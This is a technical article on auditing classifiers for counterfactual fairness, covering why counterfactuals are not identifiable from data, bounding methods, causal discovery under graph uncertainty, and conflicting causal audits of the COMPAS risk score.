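Plecko and Bareinboim (2022) prove in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that observational data and a fully specified graph don't determine the quantities behind counterfactual fairness, even without hidden common causes. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) give a medical example of the same problem in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*. If a patient took a drug and recovered, we generally can't determine from observational and experimental data, even combined, whether she would have recovered without it.

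### The range that the data allow

We can find every switch rate that fits the lender's data by dividing people into four kinds, based on whether they would have a permanent job under each nationality. The share who would have one under both is t.

| Would have a permanent job | Share | If t = 0.4 | If t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an immigrant and as a local | t | 40% | 0% |
| Only as an immigrant | 0.4 − t | 0% | 40% |
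| Only as a local | 0.6 − t | 20% | 60% |
| Under neither nationality | t | 40% | 0% |

The shares in the first two rows must add up to 0.4, and those in the first and third to 0.6, so the only unknown is t, the share in the first row. No share can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.4. The decision switches for people in the middle two rows, whose combined share is 1 − 2t. The switch rate can therefore be anything from 20 to 100 per cent.

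For general approval rates p and q, the share of people approved in both worlds satisfies

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ t ≤ min(p, q).

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Two shares can't overlap by more than the smaller one, and they must overlap if they add up to more than 1. Since the switch rate is p + q − 2t, it lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. If both approval rates are 50 per cent, the switch rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, so the classifier may be fair to everyone or to nobody. The bounds are most useful when nearly everyone gets the same decision. If both approval rates are 5 per cent, for example, the switch rate can't exceed 10 per cent.

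The same calculation applies to individuals. Among refused immigrants, the share whom the lender would have approved as locals is (0.6 − t)/0.6, which is at least a third, so the lender fails the test whatever the equations are. Among approved immigrants, the share who would still have been approved as locals is t/0.4. This can be anything from 0 to 1, so we cannot tell whether nationality helped an approved immigrant or made no difference.

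One response is to redefine counterfactual fairness with resampled noise, as *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* does (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026). If we draw a fresh U in the lending example, every immigrant has a 40 per cent chance of a permanent job in one world and a 60 per cent chance in the other, and we can get both figures from the data. But the fresh U is not that of the person who complained, so the comparison is between chances for people like her, much as if Bob's counterfactual were an immigrant picked at random.

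### Everyone shifts by the same amount

To compare each person with their own counterfactual, the auditor has to make an assumption about the structural equations. The most common is additive noise, X = g(A) + U, with U independent of A. It implies that a given change in A would shift X by the same amount for everyone whose other recorded causes are the same.

Suppose that at Nadia's college, religion causes the whole gap between the groups' average scores of 60 and 70, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Under additive noise, Nadia's 62 becomes 72, and a classmate's 52 becomes 62, which is still below the pass mark of 65.

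Data can contradict the assumption that everyone's score shifts by the same amount. Under that assumption, the two groups' scores must have the same distribution apart from the shift, so a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 5 in the other would rule it out. The lender's data also rule it out, because adding a constant to everyone's 0 or 1 can't turn 40 per cent of ones into 60 per cent.

Passing that check doesn't confirm the assumption. Suppose scores are 60 + U in Nadia's group and 70 − U in the other. This model produces the same data because a bell curve is symmetric. But Nadia's counterfactual score is now 68, and her classmate's is 78, which is enough for admission. About 38 per cent of decisions switch under additive noise, while all of them switch under the mirrored equation.

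Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, use a similar pair of equations to warn against trusting a neural network just because it fits the data well. In their example, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is U in the first group and either U − 1 or −U in the second. Someone in the second group with an outcome of −0.2 would have had an outcome of 0.8 in the first group if the equation is U − 1, but 0.2 if it is −U. Both equations give the same distribution of outcomes, so a network that reproduces the data perfectly may have learned either.

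### Everyone keeps their rank

A weaker assumption is that the equation for X is monotone, meaning that X rises with a single background variable U in both groups. People may then shift by different amounts, but they keep their rank within the group.

If X is continuous and U is independent of A, this determines the counterfactual. Let F_a be the cumulative distribution of X in group a, so that F_a(x) is the share of the group at or below x. Because X rises with U, the people at or below x are exactly those at or below the corresponding u, and F_a(x) = P(U ≤ u). The same holds for a', with the same u. Therefore

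x' = F_a'⁻¹(F_a(x)).

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove this result, which they credit to earlier work, and note that it covers additive noise as a special case. Nadia is 0.2 standard deviations above her group's average, so if the other group's standard deviation were 5, she would have scored 70 + 0.2 × 5 = 71.

With one continuous feature X, no data on A and X can contradict the assumption that people would keep their rank if A were changed. Whatever the distribution of X in each group, the auditor can let U be a person's rank within their group and write X = F_a⁻¹(U), which is monotone in U and fits perfectly. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the assumption.

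The evidence has to come from knowledge of how X arises. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues apply their methods to video streaming, where U is the capacity of a network link and X is the speed a viewer gets at a chosen video quality. Monotonicity has a physical basis in this case, because more capacity gives more speed at any quality. In simulations with known answers, a monotone model trained on randomised choices of quality had 4.1 per cent of the squared error of a standard simulator. Exam scores have no such mechanism. Nadia and Samir, who had equal scores but different amounts of coaching, would have had different scores in the other group, which the assumption doesn't allow.

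For a yes-or-no feature, the usual assumption is that the change never makes anyone lose the feature. If nobody would lose a permanent job by being a local instead of an immigrant, then t = 0.4 and the lender's switch rate is exactly 20 per cent. The auditor still can't say which refused immigrants would have been approved as locals, only that a third of them would.

### Each value reveals one background

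Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues study a broader class of bijective, or invertible, models. In these models, each value of a variable corresponds to exactly one value of U once the variable's direct causes are known. The class includes additive noise models and models in which the attribute changes the spread as well as the average.

Applied to people, invertibility means that two members of a group with the same score have the same background, as far as that score is concerned. Abduction then gives a single U and a single x', but that x' may be wrong. Both 70 + U and 70 − U are invertible. These are the only two patterns for a single continuous feature and a continuous equation, because the change must either preserve everyone's rank or reverse it. The auditor now has two possibilities instead of infinitely many, but may still have no way to choose between 72 and 68 for Nadia.

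Relabeling the values of the background variable U leaves the counterfactuals unchanged as long as both groups use the same relabeling. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two invertible models give the same counterfactuals exactly when one model's U is an invertible function of the other's and that function doesn't depend on the direct causes. The mirrored equation breaks this condition because it reverses U in only one group.

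Data can't contradict invertibility for a continuous feature, because the rank-preserving equation always fits, but they often can for a yes-or-no feature. U must then have only two values, one for each value of X, and the same share of each group must have each value. The lender's 40 and 60 per cent are possible only if the value of U that gives an immigrant a permanent job leaves a local without one. Invertibility therefore forces the switch rate of 100 per cent. This is an extreme claim about people, although the same assumption can look like a technical convenience when the feature is a test score. If the shares were 40 and 70 per cent, no invertible equation would fit.

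### Why ranks fail for several features at once

Ranking people requires putting them in a single order. A vector of features, such as a grade and an exam score together, has no single order to preserve, and invertibility still leaves infinitely many possible counterfactuals.

Suppose the college now requires at least 65 in both a course grade and an exam. Both marks average 60 in Nadia's group and 70 in the other group, and all the standard deviations are 10. Within each group, the two marks are independent and follow bell curves. Leila, who is in Nadia's group, has a grade of 70 and an exam score of 50. Measured in standard deviations from her group's averages, her background is U = (1, −1).

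If the other group's marks are 70 + 10U₁ for the grade and 70 + 10U₂ for the exam, Leila would have had 80 and 60, and the college would still have refused her. If they are instead 70 − 10U₂ and 70 + 10U₁, she would have had 80 in both, and the college would have admitted her. The second model rotates U by 90 degrees before using it. U₁ and U₂ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, so rotation doesn't change their joint distribution, and the two models produce identical data. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman give this argument in general form. It holds for any angle, so even an unlimited amount of data can't identify the right model.

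Splitting the vector sometimes helps. If the graph gives the grade and the exam score separate equations, each with its own background variable, and those variables are independent, the rank argument applies to each equation. That excludes the rotated model, in which U₁ determines the grade in one group and the exam score in the other. But the auditor then needs to know how the features affect one another, which users of the standard fairness model can leave unspecified. A photograph is much harder to split, and the deep generative models that researchers use for images are subject to the same ambiguity.

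Another remedy is to find an extra variable. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that an invertible model with vector-valued features can be identifiable if an observed variable accounts for all the dependence between the background variables and the direct causes. This variable must affect the features only through those causes and the background variables, and it must change the distribution of the background variables in enough different ways. With two features, it must take at least three values.

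Region might do this for the college. Suppose northerners average 0.5 on U₁ and 0 on U₂. In the other group, the unrotated model predicts that northerners average 75 for the grade and 70 for the exam, while the rotated model predicts 70 and 75. Their actual marks would show which model is wrong. But the auditor would have to defend the claim that region affects marks in no other way, which is hard to believe if northern schools also teach differently.

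In a test that satisfied the theorem's conditions, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues used a network to recover a whole ellipse from a single point. The unobserved background variables were the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. The network's average error was 1 per cent, compared with more than 6,500 per cent for two networks that did not use the causal structure.

When no theorem applies, the auditor can check directly whether models that fit the data equally well give different counterfactuals. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman train one network to fit the data, then train another to fit equally well while disagreeing as much as possible with the first one's counterfactuals. In a one-dimensional example where theory guarantees a unique answer, the second network's fit deteriorated as soon as it began to disagree. In a two-dimensional example, it kept fitting well until the squared disagreement was about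 as large as the typical squared change from actual to counterfactual features. An auditor using the first network's counterfactuals could therefore have been as wrong as if they had assumed that the attribute had no effect. The method can expose ambiguity but can't rule it out, since training may fail to find a second model that exists.

### Reporting bounds instead

An auditor who can't defend any of these assumptions can report the range of answers. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, show when this is necessary, assuming a known graph and no hidden common causes. The counterfactual probability of a decision is unidentifiable exactly when the profile (the set of features that describe the person) includes a feature that A affects and that in turn affects the decision.

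Leaving such features out of the profile makes the probability identifiable, but it then applies to a broader group. In the lending example, the auditor could say that immigrants in general would have had a 60 per cent chance of approval if they had been locals. To say anything about immigrants who already have a permanent job, the auditor must put X back into the profile.

Their bounds replace the unknown counterfactual features with the most and least favourable ones. For a complete profile, let w be the features that A doesn't affect, m the features that it does, and f the classifier's probability of a favourable decision. Then

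min over m of f(a', w, m) ≤ P(Ŷ(a') = 1 | x, a) ≤ max over m of f(a', w, m).

The auditor subtracts the person's actual probability of a favourable decision from the range of possible counterfactual probabilities. If the whole resulting range lies between −τ and τ, where τ is the tolerance, the classifier is fair to that person. If the whole range lies above τ or below −τ, it is unfair. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell from the data whether it is fair.

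These bounds are valid but can be wider than necessary. For a refused immigrant they run from 0 to 1, so they cannot settle whether the lender is fair. The Fréchet bounds also use the fact that 60 per cent of locals have permanent jobs. This raises the lower limit to a third, which shows that the lender is unfair to refused immigrants.

Wu, Zhang and Wu also use their bounds to adjust a classifier's decisions, matching the actual outcomes in the data as often as possible while keeping the worst case within the tolerance. They report high accuracy on real and synthetic data. But for a complete profile, guaranteeing fairness under these bounds requires that f vary by no more than 2τ as the affected features change. With a small tolerance, the classifier can hardly use those features and is close to the Level 1 predictor that Kusner and colleagues found unusable for the law school.

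In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim prove that for categorical data, background variables with a limited number of values can represent every possible answer to the counterfactual question. Four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes need 17 values per background variable. A program then draws many models that fit the data and reports the middle 95 per cent of their answers.

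They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The table shows how the probability of a score above 5 would change if a woman had been a man.

| Woman's record | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Misdemeanour, at most two prior offences | +8 to +47 |
| Felony, at most two prior offences | −6 to +31 |
| Misdemeanour, more than two prior offences | −36 to +7 |
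| Felony, more than two prior offences | −41 to −2 |

Only the first and last rows determine even the direction of the effect. For race, the effect was exactly zero only because the chosen graph had no path from race to the score, so any equations consistent with that graph would have given the same result.

These intervals are also narrower than the full range. They depend on a prior, the probability distribution that describes how plausible each model is before seeing the data. More data normally make a prior less important, but here the data can't distinguish between the remaining models. If every value of t from 0 to 0.4 were equally plausible in the lending example, the 95 per cent interval for the switch rate would be 22 to 98 per cent however many applicants the lender had. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest draws to approximate the worst case.

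In *Beyond Bounds*, Kim, Cho and Lee (2026) consider many bounds too wide to be useful and instead calculate the probability that a classifier is counterfactually fair, given a stated prior over the models that fit the data. With the same flat prior on t, the probability that the lender's switch rate is below 40 per cent would be 25 per cent. A reader who thinks nationality is unlikely to keep anyone from having a permanent job would assign a much higher probability. The figure is informative only alongside the prior, and a regulator might reasonably want the bounds as well.

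### Training against the worst case

Neural networks can't remove this ambiguity by fitting the data better. Many earlier methods use variational autoencoders, networks that infer background variables from the data and then reconstruct the data from them. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues argue in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* that these inferred variables aren't identifiable and may remain correlated with A, so a predictor built on them can be unfair.

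The final version of their paper, published in 2026, also weakens the definition of a consistent estimate. Normally, a consistent estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. They require only that it approach one of the counterfactuals that the data and the stated assumptions allow. They then train the predictor to be fair under the worst of these.

The method starts with a generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes a person's attribute, mediators and other features, and produces the mediators the person would have had with a different attribute. The discriminator is trained to distinguish actual mediators from generated ones, and the generator is trained to make them indistinguishable. If the generator succeeds fully, the generated mediators have the same distribution as the other group's mediators in the data. This requires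 that the attribute and the mediators share no hidden causes once we know the other features.

Matching that distribution isn't enough to pair each person with the right counterfactual. For a single continuous mediator with a monotone equation, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues prove that the generator approaches either a solution that preserves everyone's rank or one that reverses it. For Nadia, the first gives 72 and the second 68. Which solution the generator reaches depends on how training starts and proceeds. With several mediators, the solutions form a continuum, as with Leila's marks.

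They therefore train ten generators. The predictor, h, learns to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty, the average squared difference between its outputs for actual and generated mediators. The penalty uses whichever generator makes h look most unfair. If a change in the mediators can change h's output by at most C times as much, then for any one generator

unfairness ≤ 2C² × (generator's average squared error) + 2 × (penalty),

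where unfairness is the average squared difference between h's outputs for the actual and the true counterfactual mediators. The preprint leaves out the 2s and the square on C, but the conclusion is the same: if one generator is right and the penalty is zero, h is fair.

With a single mediator, ten generators may well include both solutions, though this isn't guaranteed. An auditor doesn't need them in that case, because both counterfactuals can be computed from the two groups' distributions. With several mediators, the solutions form a continuum and ten generators are a small sample of it, so the worst of the ten may be much milder than the worst possible.

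The experiments used one fully synthetic dataset and two based on law school records, so the true counterfactuals were known. As fractions of the average squared difference between the actual and the true counterfactual mediators, the generators' errors were 0.14, 0.05 and 0.08. These errors are small, but the simulated equations had very little noise (variance 0.01). Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues prove that the rank-preserving and rank-reversing solutions are close together when people vary little. In Nadia's group, where the standard deviation is 10 points, the two solutions differ by 16 points on average. The results therefore don't show that the method would find the right counterfactual, or cover the worst one, in a population that varies as much as Nadia's group.

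They also trained a predictor of reoffending on the COMPAS records. Compared with the official score, it reduced the false positive rate for Black defendants, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, from 41.98 to 35.19 per cent. Accuracy rose from 66.4 to 67.5 per cent, and the false negative rate rose from 26.9 to 30.3 per cent. These figures compare predictions with what defendants did. They can't confirm counterfactual fairness, because nobody knows what the defendants' records would have been if their race had been different.

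### Learning without a supplied graph

Some methods do not even require a causal graph. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Jing Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents one called CLAIRE, which generates counterfactual versions of each person and trains a predictor to give them all the same output. A further penalty reduces the predictor's reliance on features that correlate with the outcome without causing it.

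A wrong graph can hide unfairness. In one example, race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the car a person buys. A modeller who reverses the arrow from salary to car will treat the car as unaffected by race and let a supposedly fair predictor of salary use it.

CLAIRE replaces the graph with two causal assumptions. The first is that nothing causes the protected attribute, which rules out confounders such as region in the college example. The second is that the relationship between the outcome and its direct causes is the same in every group. A model of salaries would violate this assumption if employers paid women less than equally qualified men.

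Neither assumption determines how a person's features would change. Suppose that nationality in the lending example has no causes, and that people with permanent jobs are equally likely to repay whether they are immigrants or locals. Both assumptions then hold, but the switch rate can still be 20 or 100 per cent. The design and training of the network that generates the counterfactuals determine which answer it produces. Jing Ma and colleagues concede that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model, and describe their work as an initial attempt to reduce unfairness under general assumptions.

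## Testing when the graph is uncertain

An auditor who doesn't know the right causal graph can still use data to rule out many graphs. The auditor can then check whether the verdict on the classifier is the same under all the graphs that remain.

### Which arrows data can determine

Suppose that at Nadia's college, region now accounts for the whole ten-point gap between the two religious groups. Growing up in the north adds 20 points, and within each region the two groups have the same scores. Religion and score are then independent once we know a person's region. Three graphs imply this:

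- religion ← region → score
- religion → region → score
- religion ← region ← score

Tests of independence can't distinguish these graphs, however many applicants there are, so the graphs form an equivalence class. But they imply different counterfactual scores for Nadia, who grew up in the south and scored 62. Under the first graph, region is a confounder and her counterfactual score is still 62. Under the second, her family's religion affected where it lived, so with a different religion she might have grown up in the north and scored 82. Time order rules out the third graph, because an exam score can't affect where someone grew up. Time order doesn't help us choose between the other two, because religion and region are usually both settled early in life.

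Data are more informative when two arrows point to the same variable, called a collider. Suppose religion and coaching both affect scores but are otherwise unrelated. They are then independent among all applicants but associated among applicants with the same score, because someone from the lower-scoring group who did well probably had more coaching. If coaching replaced region in the three graphs above, none of them could produce this pattern, so the data determine the direction of both arrows.

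Causal discovery algorithms automate this reasoning. Some, such as PC and FCI, run many tests of independence, and FCI also allows for hidden common causes. Others, such as GES and BOSS, search for the best-fitting graph, with a penalty for extra arrows. The usual output is a partly directed graph, which has an arrow where the direction is the same in every graph in the equivalence class and a plain line where it differs.

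*Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė et al., 2023) simulated 100,000 records from a known graph with six variables and seven arrows. The PC, FCI and GES algorithms all directed four arrows correctly and left the other three as undirected lines. Knowing that one variable came before another would have settled two of those lines, because the first direction forces the second. LiNGAM directs every arrow by assuming linear equations and non-Gaussian noise. It recovered the graph when the noise was uniform but got it wrong when the noise was Gaussian, and its output had no undirected lines to indicate the uncertainty.

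Most of these algorithms also assume that there are no hidden common causes, that there is no selection bias, and that no two effects cancel exactly. Fairness datasets often violate the first two assumptions.

### Fairness under several rival models

An auditor can test the classifier under each causal model that experts propose. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. In one model, race affects whether a student needs a job, which affects study time and therefore graduation. A rival model adds arrows from race to study time and from having a job to graduation. Someone else may accept the arrows but think that study hours reflect merit and should stay fixed when race is changed.

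Requiring exact fairness under every model soon leaves only classifiers that give everyone the same output. Suppose a score is w₁G + w₂L, where G is a grade and L an exam mark. Under one model, changing a student's race adds 3 points to the grade and 1 to the exam mark. Under another, it adds 1 and 3. Exact fairness under both models requires 3w₁ + w₂ = 0 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 0, so both weights must be zero and every student gets the same score.

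Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small change, ε:

|f(x, a) − f(x', a')| ≤ ε.

If both weights are 0.1, the score changes by 0.4 under either model, so the classifier passes when ε is at least 0.4. If a model gives a distribution of counterfactuals, the change must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. During training, each model adds a penalty equal to the amount by which the change exceeds ε. The modeller chooses the smallest weight on these penalties that lets the classifier pass.

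An auditor can apply the same condition to a finished classifier by computing x' under each model and reporting the largest change in the classifier's score. A change within the tolerance can still switch a decision near the threshold. With a tolerance of 0.02, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is allowed but may mean that someone is denied a loan. The result also covers only the models on the list, so it doesn't account for a hidden cause that every expert overlooked.

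### Features that are safe under every graph

An equivalence class provides a list of graphs that doesn't depend on which experts the auditor consulted. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the class to sort features into three types. A definite descendant is a descendant of the protected attribute in every graph in the class, a possible descendant is a descendant in some graphs but not others, and a definite non-descendant is not a descendant in any of them. A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever graph is right, and the modeller doesn't need any structural equations.

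In the college example, region and score are both possible descendants of religion, so this rule leaves nothing to predict from. In simulations with ten variables, the rule raised the average prediction error from 0.621 with all the features to 1.137 with only the definite non-descendants. Adding the possible descendants reduced the error to 1.031, but predictions then changed by an average of 0.023 when the attribute changed, compared with 0.200 for a predictor that left out only the attribute itself. Zuo and colleagues derived the equivalence classes from the true graphs, so these figures don't include the effect of mistakes by a discovery algorithm.

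If the protected attribute, A, has no causes, every feature is either a definite descendant of A or a definite non-descendant. Every line at A must then be an arrow out of A, and these arrows can fix the direction of other lines. Suppose a line runs from A to B and another from B to C, with no link between A and C. Since A → B, the other arrow must be B → C. If it were C → B, B would be a collider, and we would already have identified it from the data. The same reasoning then applies to lines further from A.

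Zuo and colleagues applied this to the mathematics grades of 395 students, with sex as the protected attribute. They found that study time, going out, and weekday and weekend drinking were descendants of sex. Leaving out sex and these features raised the prediction error only from 3.490 to 3.509.

### Bounds over a partly directed graph

Many classifiers already use descendants of the protected attribute, so an auditor also needs a way to test these classifiers. Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, calculate bounds much like those of Wu, Zhang and Wu, but for a partly directed graph. They repeat the calculation for each set of features that might descend from A, and report the lowest and highest results. If a person's profile includes k possible descendants, there are at most 2ᵏ sets, so the auditor doesn't have to check every graph.

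Su and colleagues find these sets using independence tests based on the variables directly linked to A, so mistakes elsewhere in the graph affect the result less. In a simulation with 20 variables, their bounds contained the true effect for all four profiles tested, but for three of them the bounds also contained zero. For one profile the true effect was 0.211 and the interval ran from −0.023 to 0.232, so an auditor couldn't have ruled out that the classifier was fair.

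Discovery becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows, because it requires more tests and their errors accumulate. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) reduces the number of tests by grouping variables into clusters, such as all the results of a medical examination, and learning only the arrows between clusters. The method then trains a predictor to be fair in the worst case that the cluster graph allows. However, it aims for interventional fairness, which compares only averages and so can miss changes in individual decisions.

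### Resampling the data

With limited data, the equivalence class is itself an estimate. Valério and colleagues measure how much this matters by bootstrapping, which means creating new datasets by randomly sampling the original records with replacement. They run BOSS on each dataset and list every graph in the resulting class. For each graph, they fit a structural causal model, compute counterfactual inputs and count how many decisions change. The spread of these counts shows how much the verdict depends on the graph.

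The test of the method used 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table shows results for a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees. The classifier used only the two features. Each figure is the share of negative predictions that would become positive if A changed from 0 to 1.

| Restriction on the graphs | Average share | 95% interval |
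|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.187 | 0 to 0.644 |

The data and the classifier are the same in every row. With the time order imposed, about 60 per cent of these predictions switch. When Valério and colleagues drop the time order and forbid the arrow from A to X₁, almost none do. The graph must still account for the association between A and X₁, and the algorithm can do this by reversing the arrow. X₁ is then a cause of A, so it keeps its value when A changes.

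The intervals in the second and third rows don't overlap. The one near zero is narrower, but it is wrong because X₁ can't have been a cause of A, which the simulation set by a coin toss.

### Averaging over graphs

Another option is to give each graph a probability and combine their answers. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, trained a transformer on simulated causal problems with known counterfactuals. Given a new dataset and one person's record, it estimates a probability distribution for that person's counterfactual outcome without first choosing a graph. On one manufacturing dataset it took 0.12 seconds, compared with about 48,000 seconds for an earlier method that also averages over graphs. Their method assumes additive noise and no hidden variables, though it also performed well in some simulations that broke these assumptions.

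One of their examples shows what averaging can and can't do. Three variables, T, X and Y, each follow a bell curve with variance 1, and each pair has a correlation of one half. The variables can occur in any of six causal orders, and a linear model for each order fits the data exactly. Now think of T as a protected attribute measured on a scale, and ask how Y would change if T rose by one unit:

| Causal order | Change in Y | Combined probability |
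|---|---|---|
| Y before T (three graphs) | 0 | 1/2 |
| T before both X and Y (two graphs) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| X, then T, then Y (one graph) | 1/3 | 1/6 |

With 1,000 records, the network's estimates were close to this distribution. More data would bring them closer but would never show which row is right. The probabilities assume that the six orders are equally likely in advance, so an auditor who weighted them differently would get different probabilities. The average change in Y is 2/9, which none of the graphs implies, so it is better to run the classifier on each possible counterfactual, rather than once on the average, and report the probability that the decision switches.

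If T comes first, only the two graphs in the second row remain, and both give the same answer even though X affects Y in one and Y affects X in the other. This matters a great deal for COMPAS.

### One set of court records, opposite verdicts

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, together with their COMPAS scores. Researchers have used these records to test fairness methods ever since, but they disagree about the causal graph.

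Binkytė and colleagues ran four causal discovery algorithms, all with the same time order, on race, sex, age, prior offences and whether the person committed a violent crime within two years. PC and FCI produced an arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and SBCN did not. The estimated total effect of race on reoffending ranged from 0.050 to 0.125, depending on the graph. These are effects on the recorded outcome, not on a classifier's decision, but an audit of a classifier would start from the same graphs.

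Even within PC's equivalence class, reversing the edge between race and age changed the effect through age and sex from 0.096 against non-white defendants to 0.064 in their favour. Neither direction makes sense if race is fixed at birth, since neither causes the other. The association may come from how people enter court records, a form of selection that PC assumes is absent.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, audited the COMPAS score itself in three steps:

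1. They ran FCI on two-valued versions of race, sex, age, the current charge, prior offences (more than two or not) and the score (above 5 or not).
2. They used background knowledge to settle the remaining arrows. Race, sex and age could not affect one another, the criminal record could not affect any of them, and the current charge could not affect prior offences. Wherever a hidden common cause was possible, they allowed one.
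3. They sampled causal models that fit both the graph and the data. In each round, the program gives every defendant a value of the background variables that fits their record, adjusts the equations to match, and redraws the distribution of those variables. They discarded the first 2,000 rounds and kept the next 4,000.

Rho and colleagues kept only one graph after the second step. If several had remained, each would have contributed the same number of models, and the final interval would probably have been wider.

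That graph has no path from race to the score, so under it COMPAS is counterfactually fair by construction. Yet about 49 per cent of African-American defendants scored above 5, compared with about 24 per cent of the others. Under this graph, the whole gap is spurious, meaning it comes from common causes of race and the score. Rho and colleagues estimate the spurious effect at 0.23 to 0.28, a range that includes the observed gap of 0.254.

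They describe this figure as the increase in the chance of a high score if a defendant of another race had been African-American. But their graph implies that the defendant's score would not have changed. The figure compares two groups of people rather than one person under two races. They still consider the gap unfair, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it against African-American defendants.

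Zip code is a questionable example of a common cause. If race is fixed at birth, it can affect where an adult lives, which creates the causal path race → zip code → score. The structure of the graph would then no longer guarantee that COMPAS passes. A common cause would have to act at or before birth, as the parents' race or wealth might.

For age, the sampling did not converge for defendants with two or fewer prior offences. For defendants under 30 with more than two, being over 30 would have raised the chance of a high score by 3 to 37 percentage points if the charge was a misdemeanour, and by 1 to 25 if it was a felony. Older defendants as a group were 20 percentage points less likely to have a high score, so the individual and group differences have opposite signs.

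Valério and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about race. They trained three classifiers to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, without using race as an input. They placed race, sex and age before all other variables in the causal graph and allowed no arrows among the three. The table shows the average share of predictions that switch, with 95 per cent intervals.

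| Classifier | Caucasian defendants predicted not to reoffend | African-American defendants predicted to reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.422 (0.417 to 0.423) | 0.372 (0.367 to 0.373) |
| Gradient boosting | 0.288 (0.288 to 0.288) | 0.282 (0.282 to 0.282) |
| Logistic regression | 0.265 (0.245 to 0.291) | 0.391 (0.374 to 0.417) |

Between 27 and 42 per cent of the Caucasian defendants whom a classifier labelled safe would have received the opposite prediction if they had been African-American.

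### Why the two audits disagree

| | Rho and colleagues | Valério and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | The vendor's score, above 5 or not | Three classifiers trained to predict reoffending |
| Race | African-American or any other | African-American or Caucasian |
| Criminal record | Charge and prior offences, two values each | Charge, and counts of prior and juvenile offences |
| Hidden common causes | Allowed | Ruled out |
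| Equations | Any that fit | Linear |
| Graphs | 1 | 352 |

The treatment of hidden causes could by itself explain the opposite verdicts. African-American defendants have longer criminal records on average in these data. If race causes this difference, changing a defendant's race changes the record, and a classifier that uses the record may change its prediction, but if a hidden common cause is responsible, the record stays the same. The three classifiers never receive race, so all the switch rates would be zero if hidden causes explained every association between race and their inputs. If Rho and colleagues had drawn an arrow from race to prior offences, they would have created a path from race to the score and would have had to estimate an effect.

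However, the graphs don't explain the size of the switch rates. The rates for random forest and logistic regression differ by 16 percentage points for Caucasian defendants, although both models were tested on the same people with the same graphs. COMPAS is another predictor, and outside researchers can't run it on inputs of their choice, so they have to infer how it responds from the scores it has already given.

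The results also depend on how the variables are coded. Rho and colleagues put Hispanic and Caucasian defendants in the same group, and say that comparing Hispanic defendants with everyone else would have given entirely different results. They also code prior offences with only two values, which puts a defendant with 3 in the same category as one with 30. An independence test on the two-valued variable can give a different result from a test on the full count, and so lead to a different graph.

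The spurious effect of 0.23 to 0.28 is close to the switch rates of 0.27 to 0.42 only by coincidence. The spurious effect is a difference between groups that remains when race has no effect, while the switch rates measure how often decisions change because of race.

### What a narrow interval measures

Valério and colleagues conclude that their time order is enough to reveal the classifiers' bias with high confidence. For gradient boosting, the interval has no visible width, even though it covers 352 graphs. But the graphs give similar results largely because they share the assumptions that race has no causes, that there are no hidden variables and that the equations are linear.

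Under those assumptions, the effect of race on a feature equals the difference between the two groups' averages, whichever arrows connect the features. This is why the two graphs with T first gave the same answer in the example from Han and colleagues. The 352 graphs can still give slightly different counterfactual values, for instance because some adjust for age or leave out a weak link. Decision trees may hide these small differences. For example, a tree that separates defendants with two prior offences from those with three will treat counterfactual counts of 2.1 and 2.3 alike.

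Valério and colleagues also measured directly how much the graphs differ, on a scale from 0, where all the graphs have the same arrows, to 1, where every arrow appears in half of them. Adding the time order reduced this measure from 0.59 to 0.26 for the graph as a whole, but raised it from 0.26 to 0.33 for the part made up of race and its descendants. The switch-rate intervals became narrower even though the graphs differed more in what race affects, so the width of the intervals is a poor guide to how well the data determine the graph.

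The intervals also leave out error from the linear model, which shifts everyone's number of prior offences by the same amount and so can give a defendant with no prior offences a counterfactual count below zero. They leave out sampling error as well, because they treat the test set of 1,230 defendants as fixed. Even if the gradient-boosting rate of 0.288 were based on all 1,230, sampling error would add about 2.5 percentage points in each direction.

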